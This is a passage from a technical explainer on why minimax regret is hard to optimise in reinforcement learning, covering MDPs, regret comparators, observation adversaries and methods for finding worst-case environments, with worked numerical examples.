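# Why minimax regret is hard to optimise in reinforcement learning

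## What minimax regret asks of a learning agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards how to act over a sequence of steps. Standard methods look for the behaviour that earns the most reward on average in one fixed environment. Minimax regret is a goal for an agent that does not know which environment it will face, or that has an opponent working against it. Regret is the gap between what the agent earns in a given case and what a chosen benchmark earns in the same case. The goal is to find the behaviour whose largest regret, across all possible cases, is as small as possible.

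Minimax regret is older than reinforcement learning. The statistician Leonard Savage suggested it without endorsing it, and researchers had some success applying it to one-off decisions. Regan and Boutilier, in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, then adapted it to sequences of decisions with partly unknown rewards. Belaire, Varakantham and Lo (2023), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Regret Neighborhoods*, turned to it to protect learning agents against tampering with their observations. In the version of that work presented at the AAMAS conference in 2024, they gave three reasons why an agent cannot easily optimise minimax regret directly, all of which concern the standard tools of reinforcement learning.

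### Markov decision processes and two ways to solve them

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual model of step-by-step choice. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$ that the next state will be $s'$. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a rescue team crossing a disaster area. The state could be the team's position, the actions could be the directions it can try, and the transition probabilities could be the chances that rubble stops it.

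A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Its value from a state is the expected total reward of following it from there:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots \mid s_0=s\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In an example from Murphy's (2025) survey *Reinforcement Learning*, $\gamma=0.99$, so a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17.

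If the agent knows the rewards and probabilities, it can find a best policy by value iteration. It starts with any guess at the value of each state and then updates every guess from the values of the states that might follow:

$$V_{k+1}(s)=\max_{a}\left[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s' \mid s,a)\,V_k(s')\right]$$

Suppose a corridor of three cells leads to an exit, with a reward of 1 for stepping out, a discount factor of 0.9, and every guess starting at zero. The first sweep gives the cell beside the exit a value of 1 and leaves the others at zero. The second gives the middle cell 0.9, and the third gives the far cell 0.81, so value spreads backward from the exit one cell per sweep. In problems with loops and chance, the guesses may never settle exactly, but each sweep shrinks the largest error to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. Once the errors are small, the agent chooses the action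 with the largest term in brackets in each state. Q-learning applies much the same update to moves the agent tries, so it doesn't need a model of the environment.

All this relies on optimal substructure, which means that from any point along a best plan, the rest of the plan is itself a best plan for the problem starting at that point. A robot in the middle cell can work out its best move without knowing how it got there, and that move remains correct as part of a longer plan from the far cell. Without optimal substructure, a value stored for the middle cell might be wrong for some of the plans that pass through it.

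The other route skips the table of values. The policy is a function with adjustable parameters $\theta$, usually a neural network, and the agent changes the parameters a little at a time in whatever direction raises the expected total reward $J(\theta)$. That direction is the policy gradient. It has a convenient form:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

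Here $\tau$ is one simulated run and $R(\tau)$ is its total discounted reward. The agent runs its current policy, adds up the reward, adjusts the parameters to make the actions in high-reward runs more likely, and repeats the process with the new policy. The method works well with continuous actions, such as steering angles, for which a maximum over all actions is hard to compute. However, a single run gives only a noisy estimate of the average reward, and Murphy warns that this can make learning slow. The runs must also come from the situation in which the policy will have to perform, which is not very difficult to arrange when the agent has only one environment to learn.

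### From value to minimax regret

Now suppose there are several cases, and let $u$ stand for one of them: a possible environment, or a possible strategy of an opponent. Regan and Boutilier build up the criterion in three stages, which in the present notation read:

$$\mathrm{reg}(\pi,u)=V^{*}_{u}-V^{\pi}_{u}$$

$$\mathrm{MR}(\pi)=\max_{u}\ \mathrm{reg}(\pi,u)$$

$$\mathrm{MMR}=\min_{\pi}\ \mathrm{MR}(\pi)$$

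The top line is the regret of policy $\pi$ in case $u$, with all values measured from the starting state. The comparator $V^{*}_{u}$ is the value of the best policy for case $u$, which the agent could have picked only by knowing $u$ beforehand (some work uses other comparators). The middle line is the policy's maximum regret, its largest regret in any case. The bottom line is the minimax regret, the smallest maximum regret that any allowed policy can achieve, and a policy that achieves it is a minimax-regret policy. For problems that use costs instead of rewards, the subtraction is reversed.

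The main rival is the maximin value,

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u}\ V^{\pi}_{u},$$

which is the best worst-case value, with no comparator at all. Much of the literature on robust planning uses this objective.

Minimax regret and maximin return can favour different actions even in a one-step problem with two environments. In environment A, action 1 gives a reward of 10 and action 2 gives 4. In environment B, action 1 gives 1 and action 2 gives 2. The agent must choose before it learns which environment it is in.

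| Policy | Pay in A | Pay in B | Worst pay | Regret in A | Regret in B | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Action 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Action 1 with probability 6/7 | 64/7 | 8/7 | 8/7 | 6/7 | 6/7 | 6/7 |

Under maximin the agent takes action 2, because it guarantees a reward of at least 2, while action 1 guarantees only 1. Under minimax regret the agent prefers action 1, because it falls at most 1 short of the best available reward, while action 2 can fall 6 short.

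The agent can do slightly better by randomising. If it plays action 1 with probability $p$, its regret is $6(1-p)$ in A and $p$ in B. Raising $p$ lowers the first and raises the second, so the maximum regret is smallest when the two are equal, at $p=6/7$, where it falls from 1 to 6/7. Randomising doesn't help under maximin in this example, because the reward in B is $2-p$ and any chance of action 1 lowers it. In *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) note that an agent generally needs random policies to hedge in this way. Lutz and colleagues nevertheless rule them out, mainly to keep the number of candidate policies finite. They judge the restriction mild on their test problems, though in this example it would raise the maximum regret by 1/7.

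### Why anyone wants it

Maximin is often criticised because it can be very conservative. Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, attribute this to confusing a policy that performs badly with an environment in which every policy performs badly. Environment B is the second kind, since no policy can get a return above 2 there, yet B alone determines the maximin choice. If the reward for action 1 in environment A rose from 10 to 1,000, a maximin agent would still take action 2, losing 996 if the environment turned out to be A.

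Larger problems show the same pattern. Rigter and colleagues consider a doctor planning treatment for a patient who may respond differently from the average, and they cite earlier findings that plans for the worst case can do poorly in most possible scenarios. The standard algorithms often make this worse by letting every unknown quantity take its worst value at once, which may be impossible.

How much this caution lowers scores varies in practice. In tests by Belaire and colleagues on Atari games, CARRL, a maximin defence, scored 13 at *Pong* without interference, while an ordinary learner scored 21; at *BankHeist* the scores were 849 and 1,350. Under attack at *Pong*, however, CARRL scored 11 and the ordinary learner −20. But WocaR, which also takes account of the worst case, scored 21 at *Pong* and 1,220 at *BankHeist* without interference. Some of CARRL's loss therefore comes from its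 particular method rather than from maximin itself.

If a policy's maximum regret is $\delta$, then in every possible case, no other policy would have achieved a payoff more than $\delta$ higher. A maximin policy instead guarantees a minimum payoff. Someone who needs at least 2 to survive should take action 2 in the example, even though this means missing a much larger payoff in A. The choice between the objectives therefore depends partly on what the agent is for.

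If the best achievable value is the same in every case, regret is that constant minus the policy's value, so minimising the maximum regret and maximising the worst-case value rank policies identically. An example from Engelen and colleagues nearly meets this condition. A machine part slips by an unknown amount $p$ between 0 and 1, an engineer picks a setting $c$ from the nine values $0, 1/8, \dots, 1$, and the chance of success is $1-(p-c)^2$. Some setting is nearly perfect for every amount of slip, and both objectives recommend $c=1/2$, with a maximum regret of 1/4. The objectives can recommend different policies when the best achievable value is much higher in some cases than in others.

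### Two kinds of opponent

The cases $u$ can come from two sources. One is an unknown environment. An uncertain MDP is a set of possible MDPs, one of which is the true one, that share the same states and actions but may differ in their rewards, transition probabilities, or both. For the rescue team, each MDP in the set is a possible layout of blocked and open routes. The set may be a finite list, as Lutz and colleagues assume, or a continuous range of probabilities, as with the slipping machine part. Nature can be treated as an opponent who picks the environment that is worst for the agent's policy, although no real opponent need exist. Nature picks once, and the environment then stays the same for the whole run.

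The other source is an observation adversary, an opponent that changes what the agent sees but cannot touch the world itself. The standard illustration is a stop sign with a few marks on it that make a self-driving car read it as a speed limit. When the true state is $s$, the adversary shows the agent a state $z=\mu(s)$, where $\mu$ is the adversary's policy. It must stay within a small neighbourhood of the truth:

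$$\mu(s)\in N(s), \qquad N(s)=\{\,z : \lVert z-s\rVert\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

The number $\varepsilon$ limits how far the false observation can be from the true state, with distance measured differently depending on the task. In the driving simulations of Belaire and colleagues, the adversary slightly shifts the apparent position of a nearby vehicle, and in the Atari games it moves the picture by several pixels. They justify the limit by assuming that an agent could recognise and disregard a wild distortion, such as a car appearing out of nowhere.

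Under such an attack, the agent chooses the action $\pi(z)$ to suit the state $z$ it sees, but the reward $R(s,\pi(z))$ and the next state depend on its true state $s$. Maximum regret is the largest regret over all attacks $\mu$.

With either opponent, regret here means the shortfall of one finished policy in its worst case. Much of reinforcement learning theory instead uses the word for the total loss an agent builds up during training.

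### The three obstacles

Belaire and colleagues wanted to train neural-network policies with low maximum regret against observation adversaries. They gave the following three reasons for optimising a surrogate, an easier quantity that adds up step by step, instead of maximum regret.

To find a policy's maximum regret, the agent has to consider every adversary policy $\mu$ that respects the neighbourhoods. There can be infinitely many of these when observations are continuous, as positions and speeds are, because even a single neighbourhood then contains infinitely many false states. The agent also does not know during training which adversary policy it will face.

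Maximum regret lacks optimal substructure, the property that lets value iteration and Q-learning safely build a plan from solutions to its later parts. The continuation that minimises maximum regret from a later state may not be part of the plan that minimises it from the start. Updating each state's regret from the regrets of its successors is therefore not guaranteed to produce a minimax-regret policy.

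**The gradient seems to need a combinatorial number of simulations.** A policy gradient for maximum regret has to reflect how the policy performs under the different ways an adversary could alter its observations, and the number of combinations multiplies with every step. Five possible false readings at each of ten steps give $5^{10}$ sequences, nearly ten million. The 2023 version of the paper attributed the difficulty to the formula itself, which contains a minimum over neighbouring states that is not straightforward to differentiate, though the paper mentions that a smooth approximation could replace the minimum.

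## Choosing what the policy is compared with

Regret is a subtraction, and its first term is a matter of choice. Regan and Boutilier used the value of the best policy for the case at hand. When Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2024), in *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, listed their three obstacles, they had a different comparator in mind: the trained policy's own value when nobody tampers with its observations. At least two more are in use. All of them fit the form

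$$\mathrm{reg}(\pi,u)=C(\pi,u)-V^{\pi}_{u}$$

where $C$ is the comparator and $u$ is an environment or, for an observation adversary, an attack $\mu$. In the table, $V^{\pi}$ is the value of a policy that sees the true states, $V^{\pi,\mu}$ is its value under attack $\mu$, and $\pi_B$ is a baseline policy chosen in advance.

| Comparator | Regret | Varies with the environment or attack | Varies with the trained policy |
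|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy for the true environment | $\max_{\pi'}V^{\pi'}_{u}-V^{\pi}_{u}$ | Yes | No |
| Same policy without an attack | $V^{\pi}-V^{\pi,\mu}$ | No, if the first observation is true | Yes |
| Best policy against the same adversary | $\max_{\pi'}V^{\pi',\mu}-V^{\pi,\mu}$ | Yes | No |
| Fixed baseline policy | $V^{\pi_B}_{u}-V^{\pi}_{u}$ | Usually | No |

Much of the difficulty depends on whether the comparator varies from case to case and whether it varies with the trained policy, as listed in the last two columns. If it varies from case to case, the worst case may not be the one where the policy scores lowest, because the comparator may be low there too. The search for the worst case then has to track both the policy's score and the comparator. If the comparator varies with the trained policy, training can reduce regret by lowering the comparator, and the policy gradient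 gains an extra term. If it varies with neither, it is a constant, so minimax regret again reduces to maximin.

### The best policy for the true environment

When the environment is unknown, the standard comparator is the optimal policy for the true environment. Engelen and colleagues note that, in any single environment, a policy with no memory or randomness attains the best value, and that an algorithm can find this value in polynomial time. Training is harder because one policy must handle every possible environment. Rigter and colleagues point out that this policy may need memory when the unknown parameters are linked across states, because what has happened so far is then evidence about what will happen next.

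Against an observation adversary, the same comparator achieves very little. The environment is known and only the observations are false, so the best value with true observations is one number, $V^{*}(s_0)$, whatever the attack. The minimax-regret policy is therefore just the maximin policy. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, define a related quantity called exploitability:

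$$\mathrm{Expl}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\min_{\mu}V^{\pi',\mu}-\min_{\mu}V^{\pi,\mu}$$

This quantity has the form of a regret, but its first term is also constant, so minimising it is maximin again. Regret can give a different answer from maximin in this setting only if the comparator's value varies.

### The same policy without an attack

Belaire and colleagues measure regret from the first state the agent observes, $z_0$:

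$$\delta^{\pi,\mu}(z_0)=V^{\pi}(z_0)-V^{\pi,\mu}(z_0)$$

Both terms are values of the same policy, the first calculated as if every observation were true and the second as if the adversary had been altering them. If $z_0$ is false, the first term is the value of starting in a state the agent isn't in, and for a given true starting state it then depends on both the policy and the attack. If $z_0$ is true, the first term doesn't depend on the attack. This simplifies the search for the worst case, because the attack that causes the most regret is then the one that leaves the policy with the lowest value.

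The weakness appears when a policy is chosen to minimise this regret. Suppose the first observation is true and the policy always picks the same action. False observations can't change what it does, so its value is the same with or without an attack, and its regret is zero under every attack. No policy can have a lower worst-case regret, because the adversary can always show the truth, which gives a regret of exactly zero. Always steering a car left is therefore a minimax-regret policy by this definition, and so is always steering it right.

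If regret is measured against a policy's own score without an attack, a useless policy that scores 0 with or without an attack has a regret of 0. A useful policy that scores 20 without an attack and 18 under the worst one has a regret of 2, so minimising regret favours the useless policy. To apply the other comparators to the same two policies, suppose that the best possible scores are 20 without the attack and 19 under it, and that a baseline policy scores 15 without the attack and 10 under it.

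| Comparator | Maximum regret of the useful policy | Maximum regret of the useless policy |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy with true observations (20 in both cases) | 2 | 20 |
| Same policy without an attack | 2 | 0 |
| Best policy in each case (20 and 19) | 1 | 20 |
| Baseline (15 and 10) | −5 | 15 |

The useless policy ranks higher only when each policy is compared with its own unattacked score. The −5 means the useful policy beats the baseline by at least 5 in both cases.

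*Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues, 2022) defines a policy's "robustness regret" as its ordinary value minus its value under noisy observations, with an adversary as a special case of the noise. It proves that every constant policy has zero robustness regret. Both values are measured from the true starting state, so its version of the result holds even if the first observation is false.

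A bound from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, shows where the pull toward constant behaviour comes from:

$$\max_{s}\left[V^{\pi}(s)-\min_{\mu}V^{\pi,\mu}(s)\right]\le\alpha\,\max_{s}\max_{z\in N(s)}D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid z)\big)$$

The distance $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ ranges from 0, when the policy has the same action probabilities at both states, to 1, when it takes no action in common at the two states. The most direct way to shrink the right-hand side is to act alike in neighbouring states. If neighbourhoods overlap across the whole state space, the right-hand side reaches zero only when the policy acts alike everywhere. The bound is also loose, because with a discount factor of 0.99, $\alpha$ is about 19,800 times the largest reward, while two values can differ by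 at most 200 times the largest reward. The bound is therefore informative only if the distance stays below about 0.01 for every pair of neighbouring states.

Ignoring observations can be better than using them. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example in which the adversary can make the ordinary best policy choose wrongly in every state and earn nothing, while a policy that acts at random still collects some reward. Under this definition of regret, however, such policies count as optimal in every problem, even those where a policy that uses its observations would do far better.

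This can affect comparisons of real agents too. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2024) reports scores for two defences on the Atari game *Freeway*. The maximin defence CARRL scored 18.5 without an attack, and 19.1 and 15.4 under two kinds of attack. RAD, which Belaire and colleagues had designed to keep regret low, scored 33.2, 30.0 and 27.7. CARRL lost at most 3.1 points under attack and RAD lost up to 5.5, so CARRL has the lower measured regret, although RAD scored at least 10 points more in every condition. The true maximum losses could be larger, since these figures cover only two attacks. The scores also show that RAD had not collapsed into a policy that ignores the screen.

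Belaire and colleagues do have a reply: RAD-DRN, one of their methods, weighs value against their regret measure. The later paper with Sinha likewise maximises unattacked value while reducing the damage from attacks. If a method could use exact regret in this way, with weight $\beta$ and a true first observation, its objective would be

$$V^{\pi}-\beta\max_{\mu}\left(V^{\pi}-V^{\pi,\mu}\right)=(1-\beta)\,V^{\pi}+\beta\min_{\mu}V^{\pi,\mu}$$

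In the example, the useless policy now scores 0 and the useful one scores $20-2\beta$, so the useful policy scores higher for any weight $\beta$ below 10. But the right-hand side no longer contains a comparison. For weights between 0 and 1 it is a weighted average of ordinary value and worst-case value, and at $\beta=1$ it is maximin. The actual methods use surrogates for regret, so the equation describes them only loosely. Still, it suggests that adding value back in avoids useless policies by moving the objective toward a compromise between ordinary training and maximin.

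Jarne Ornia and colleagues set a threshold instead. Their method first requires the policy's ordinary value to be within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the best, then minimises robustness regret among the policies that pass. With a best value of 20 and a tolerance of 2, any policy with a value below 18 is excluded, including the useless one. The designer has to pick the tolerance, but it is in the same units as the reward, so it is clear how much ordinary value the policy may give up.

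### The best policy against the same adversary

The remaining comparator for observation attacks is the value of the best policy that anyone could have prepared for the adversary in question. The maximum regret is then

$$\max_{\mu}\left[\max_{\pi'}V^{\pi',\mu}-V^{\pi,\mu}\right]$$

Regret measured against the best policy under the same attack counts only avoidable losses. If an attack would ruin every policy, the comparator's return falls too, so the trained policy is not penalised. A policy that performs equally badly with and without an attack gets no credit for consistency, because the comparator does not depend on the policy being evaluated.

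The price is that the comparator must also act on false observations. Suppose a robot has to turn left in one room and right in another. If the adversary swaps the two pictures, a policy prepared for the swap can reverse it and lose nothing. But if the adversary shows the same picture in both rooms, no single observation can tell them apart, and the best policy has to remember how it got there. This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent receives only evidence about the state. The usual treatment replaces the state with a belief $b$, a probability for each possible true state. After taking action $a$ and seeing $z$, the agent updates it:

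$$b'(s')\propto\mu(z\mid s')\sum_{s}T(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)$$

Here $\mu(z\mid s')$ is the probability that the adversary shows $z$ when the true state is $s'$. Planning now has to cover beliefs, and there are infinitely many of them even with only two rooms.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, describe an agent that crosses a grid toward a target worth 1, past traps that subtract 1 from its reward each time it enters one. The adversary can report any adjacent cell as the agent's position. The policy that is optimal without an adversary reaches the target when it sees its true position, but its worst adversary steers it into a trap repeatedly, so its losses grow without limit. A POMDP solver then computed a policy against this same adversary. With a memory of eight internal states, that policy earned close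 to the full reward, so almost all the loss was avoidable. Zhang and colleagues didn't attempt the same for their simulated robots, because the solvers of the time could handle only much smaller problems.

Better software is unlikely to remove the difficulty altogether. In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out that even an approximately best memoryless policy against one fixed attack is NP-hard to compute, so no method is fast on every instance unless P equals NP. That computation gives only a single comparator value, before any search over attacks or policies. The hardness comes from the false observations. If the adversary can tamper only with actions, they show that the best defence can be computed in polynomial time in a fully observable environment.

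Liu and colleagues apply this comparator to a series of runs, and the agent may switch policies between runs as it learns about its attacker. They prove that if the comparator may be any policy, no algorithm can always drive the average regret toward zero at a practical rate, even when the adversary has only one false state available in each true state. Their proof requires the true and false states to differ sharply in rewards and transitions, so they leave open whether the result applies where small changes in state have small effects. To get around this limit, they prepare a finite list of policies and compare the agent with the best one on the list. The agent then needs repeated runs to learn which policy to use. Belaire and colleagues say it needed 800 runs in the tests, and they object that a self-driving car cannot wait until after a crash to adapt.

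### A policy already in use

A hospital or company often has a working policy and records of how it performed, and wants to know whether a new policy is safe to adopt. For this situation, Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, proposed the following objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{u}\left(V^{\pi}_{u}-V^{\pi_B}_{u}\right)$$

Maximising the worst-case difference in return between the policy and a baseline is the same as minimising the maximum regret against that baseline. Keeping the baseline gives a difference of zero in every environment, so the solution is never worse than the baseline, provided the true environment is in the set considered.

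Their example has two possible environments. Action 1 is worth 3 in the first and 1 in the second, action 2 is worth 2 in both, and the baseline is worth 2 in the first and 1 in the second. Neither action guarantees an improvement, since action 1 merely matches the baseline in the second environment and action 2 merely matches it in the first. Choosing between them with a fair coin earns 2.5 and 1.5 on average, which is 1/2 more than the baseline in each environment.

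The usual safety check requires a new policy's worst value to be at least the baseline's best value. It would reject this policy, whose worst value is 1.5, because the baseline's best value is 2, even though those two values come from different environments. The baseline's own worst value is 1, so it would also fail the check if compared with itself.

Comparing both policies in the same environment is fairer but harder. The worst environment is then the one where the new policy does worst relative to the baseline, and some transitions affect both policies. Petrik and colleagues stated that finding this environment is NP-hard even for a single given policy. Engelen and colleagues later noted that the proof relied on a restriction on the policies, and proved hardness without it. If the transitions under the baseline's actions are known exactly, the baseline's value is a constant and the problem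 becomes maximin, which is solvable in polynomial time. Petrik and colleagues used this to build an approximate algorithm. It treats the estimates of those transitions as exact, reasoning that the records come from running the baseline. The safety guarantee then depends on the estimates being accurate.

### Matching the comparator to the purpose

For a planner facing an unknown environment, the best policy for the true environment is usually the right comparator, because minimising regret against it limits how much the planner can miss out on. If an organisation only needs to decide whether to replace its current policy, that policy is a more useful comparator, though if it is poor, a new policy can beat it and still be far from the best.

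For observation attacks, each comparator has a drawback. The best policy against the same adversary is the most informative comparator, but it is practical only for small problems or a short list of attackers. The policy's own unattacked value is much easier to obtain, and comparing against it works well for measuring how sensitive a good policy is to tampering. However, a training objective based on that comparison needs a separate requirement on value. If the goal is a guaranteed minimum score under attack, the designer can use maximin, which needs no comparator.

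## Finding the worst case for a given policy

To compute a policy's maximum regret, the designer has to find the attack or environment in which it falls furthest short of its comparator. Suppose an observation adversary can choose among three observations in each state, and always shows the same one in the same state. With ten states, it has $3^{10}=59{,}049$ possible policies. With 100 states it has about $5\times10^{47}$, and with continuous observations it has infinitely many. Belaire and colleagues listed this as the first obstacle. It rules out testing the adversary's policies one by one, but that isn't necessary when the agent's policy is fixed.

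### The adversary's own decision problem

In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues proved that the strongest observation adversary against a fixed policy is the optimal policy of an ordinary MDP. The states are the same as before. The adversary's "actions" are the observations it may show, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. When it shows $z$ in state $s$, the agent takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a\mid z)$, and the environment responds as usual. Value iteration therefore works, with a minimum over observations in place of the maximum over actions:

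$$V_{k+1}(s)=\min_{z\in N(s)}\sum_a \pi(a\mid z)\left[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V_k(s')\right]$$

With ten states and three observations in each, a sweep compares only 30 options. If the discount factor is 0.9, 44 sweeps reduce the error to less than 1% of its initial size, for a total of 1,320 comparisons. With 100 states, the same precision takes 13,200 comparisons. So few comparisons are enough because the observation the adversary shows in one state doesn't limit what it can show in another, so the best choice in each state depends only on the values of the states that follow.

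The result is the policy's lowest value under any attack. If the comparator doesn't depend on the attack, subtracting this value from the comparator gives the maximum regret exactly. If the comparator depends on a possibly false first observation, the designer can solve the MDP once for each observation the adversary could show first. A policy with memory needs a larger MDP, because its memory becomes part of the adversary's state.

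The three-state example from Zhang and colleagues can be checked by hand. In state 1, action 2 earns a reward of 1 and moves the agent to state 2. In states 2 and 3, action 1 earns 1 and leaves the agent where it is. The other actions earn nothing. Action 1 in state 1 leaves the agent there, and action 2 moves it from state 2 to state 3 or from state 3 to state 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that always takes the rewarded action has a value of 100 from every state.

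In each of the three states, the adversary can show the agent any of the three, so it has 27 policies. Suppose value iteration starts from zero. In the first sweep, the adversary can trigger an unrewarded action in every state by showing state 2 in place of state 1, and state 1 in place of the other two. The values therefore stay at zero and the calculation ends, giving the policy a maximum regret of 100 against its own unattacked value.

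The simple value iteration can overstate maximum regret if the adversary is never allowed to show two states as the same one, because this rule links its choices in different states. Belaire and colleagues' definition requires the rule, since their formula for the value under attack recovers the true state from the observation. The attack above breaks the rule by showing both state 2 and state 3 as state 1. If the agent starts in state 2, an adversary that follows the rule can trigger one unrewarded action there, but it can't then do the same in state 3. The value is 99 instead of 0, and the regret falls from 100 to 1.

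Continuous observations make the table of values infinite, but the adversary's problem is still an MDP. Ordinary reinforcement learning handles infinitely many policies by training a neural network. The same method can train an adversary, though it may miss the strongest attack.

### A new policy has a new worst case

The adversary's MDP contains the agent's policy, so every change to the policy creates a new MDP. In the three-state example, the policy that does the opposite of the best one in every state earns nothing with true observations. But under the attack that ruins the best policy, all its mistakes become rewarded actions, and its value is 100.

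A designer who trained an agent against that one attack could therefore end up with a policy whose worst case is true observations, and which fails completely when nobody interferes. Retraining on true observations would bring back the original policy and its vulnerability to the attack, so the designer could keep alternating between the two policies.

A single best policy may also not exist. Zhang and colleagues use the same example to show that no memoryless policy has the highest worst-case value from every state. Always taking action 1 guarantees a value of 100 from states 2 and 3 but nothing from state 1, while acting at random guarantees 50 from all three. To raise the value from state 1, the agent must sometimes take action 2 there, which lets the adversary trigger the same choice in states 2 and 3. The designer therefore has to fix where the agent starts before looking for a best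 policy.

Simply attacking an agent while it learns can also prevent it from learning the task, instead of making it more robust. Zhang and colleagues tried this on *Hopper*, in which a simulated one-legged robot learns to move forward. When tested without attacks, an ordinary agent scored 3,168, an agent that had been attacked in half of its training steps scored 174, and one that had been attacked throughout training scored 6.

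### When the comparator moves as well

In an uncertain MDP, a change of environment can change both terms of the regret: the best policy's return and the given policy's return. *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (Xu, Perrault and colleagues, 2021) identifies this as the main obstacle to estimating maximum regret quickly, because each new environment may have a new best policy, and measuring the regret requires finding that policy first.

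The worst environment may also be somewhere unexpected. Engelen and colleagues give an example with one unknown probability $x$, which can be anything from 0 to 1, and a discount factor of 1/2. From the start, the agent reaches a dead end with probability $x$ and a goal worth 2 otherwise. Policy 1 goes back from the dead end to the start and tries again, which takes one step and earns nothing. Policy 2 gives up there. Their values from the start are

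$$V^{1}=\tfrac12\left(x\cdot\tfrac12V^{1}+(1-x)\cdot2\right)=\frac{4(1-x)}{4-x},\qquad V^{2}=1-x,$$

and the gap between them is

$$V^{1}-V^{2}=\frac{x(1-x)}{4-x}.$$

If these are the only two options at the dead end, trying again is at least as good in every environment, so the gap is policy 2's regret. At $x=0$ the regret is zero because the agent never reaches the dead end, so what it would do there doesn't matter. At $x=1$ the regret is also zero because the agent never reaches the goal, however often it tries. For values of $x$ in between, giving up is worse than trying again. Setting the derivative to zero gives $x^2-8x+4=0$, so the regret is largest at $x=4-2\sqrt3\approx0.536$, where it is $7-4\sqrt3\approx0.072$. Policy 2 loses about 13% of the attainable value there, but a designer who checked only $x=0$ and $x=1$ would conclude that it was optimal.

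In this example, both policies' values fall steadily as $x$ rises, so a maximin planner can find each policy's worst case at $x=1$ without searching the interior. The interior peak in regret comes from subtracting one value from the other.

The loop back to the start also matters. Engelen and colleagues prove that the largest gap between two given policies is at an extreme environment if the unknown probabilities can vary independently and no uncertain choice that both policies use lies on a loop. The gap is then linear in each unknown probability, so it is largest when each one is at an end of its interval. A loop can make the same unknown probability count more than once, which is why $x$ appears in the denominator above.

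When the transition probabilities are known but the rewards are not, the worst case is always at an extreme of the possible reward functions, even if the MDP has loops. This is because the policy's shortfall against any fixed alternative policy is linear in the rewards, and its regret is the largest of these shortfalls. But there can be far too many extremes to check. An MDP with ten states and five actions has 50 rewards, and if each has its own lower and upper limit, there are $2^{50}$ extreme reward functions, more than a quadrillion.

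### Sampling environments

The simplest approach is to try some environments and record the largest regret. Any environment $u$ and any alternative policy $\pi'$ yield a guarantee in one direction:

$$V^{\pi'}_{u}-V^{\pi}_{u}\ \le\ V^{*}_{u}-V^{\pi}_{u}\ \le\ \mathrm{MR}(\pi)$$

If the two values on the left are accurate, maximum regret is at least their difference. It could be much larger, either because a worse environment exists or because $\pi'$ isn't the best policy for $u$. Both errors lower the estimate, so a search for bad cases can show that a policy is poor but not that it is good.

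In the dead-end example, sampling works well. Checking $x=0, 0.1, 0.2$ and so on up to 1 gives a largest regret of 0.0714, which is 99.5% of the true maximum. But a grid with 11 values for each of 20 unknown probabilities would have more than $10^{20}$ points.

Random sampling avoids the grid, but it bounds how often a policy's regret is high rather than how high it can get. If a designer fixes a policy, draws 1,000 environments at random and finds a largest regret of 5, then with 95% confidence, fewer than 0.3% of environments drawn the same way would have a regret above 5. The regret in those rare environments could still be 6 or 600, and minimax regret is meant to protect against such cases.

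In tests with two unknown parameters, Engelen and colleagues estimated regret by sampling 1,000 environments, which they note understates the true regret. In their simulation of a data centre's cooling system, the largest sampled regret for a single policy averaged 14.3. They also divided the parameter ranges into 100 cells and compared the best value at the centre of each cell with a policy's worst value anywhere in that cell. By this measure, every policy they considered had a maximum regret of at least 41.5. This second method can overstate regret because the two values may come from different environments. The wide gap between the estimates leaves the true figure quite uncertain.

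Underestimates of worst-case regret are especially troublesome when the designer uses them to choose a policy. Among many candidates, the one with the lowest measured regret may be the one whose worst case the search missed.

### Constraint generation

Regan and Boutilier used a method that looks for bad cases only where they affect the choice of policy. It applies to problems with known transition probabilities and unknown rewards. It represents a policy by its visitation frequencies $f(s,a)$, the discounted total probability of being in state $s$ and taking action $a$. The policy's value is then $\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)f(s,a)$, which is linear in $f$. For a given reward function, the requirement that regret be at most $\delta$ is therefore a linear constraint. There are far too many such constraints to write down, so the method adds them one at a time:

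1. Start with a short list of reward functions, and find the policy with the smallest maximum regret over that list.
2. Search all the allowed reward functions for the one that gives this policy the most regret.
3. If the policy's regret there is no larger than its maximum over the list, stop.
4. Otherwise, add that reward function to the list and repeat.

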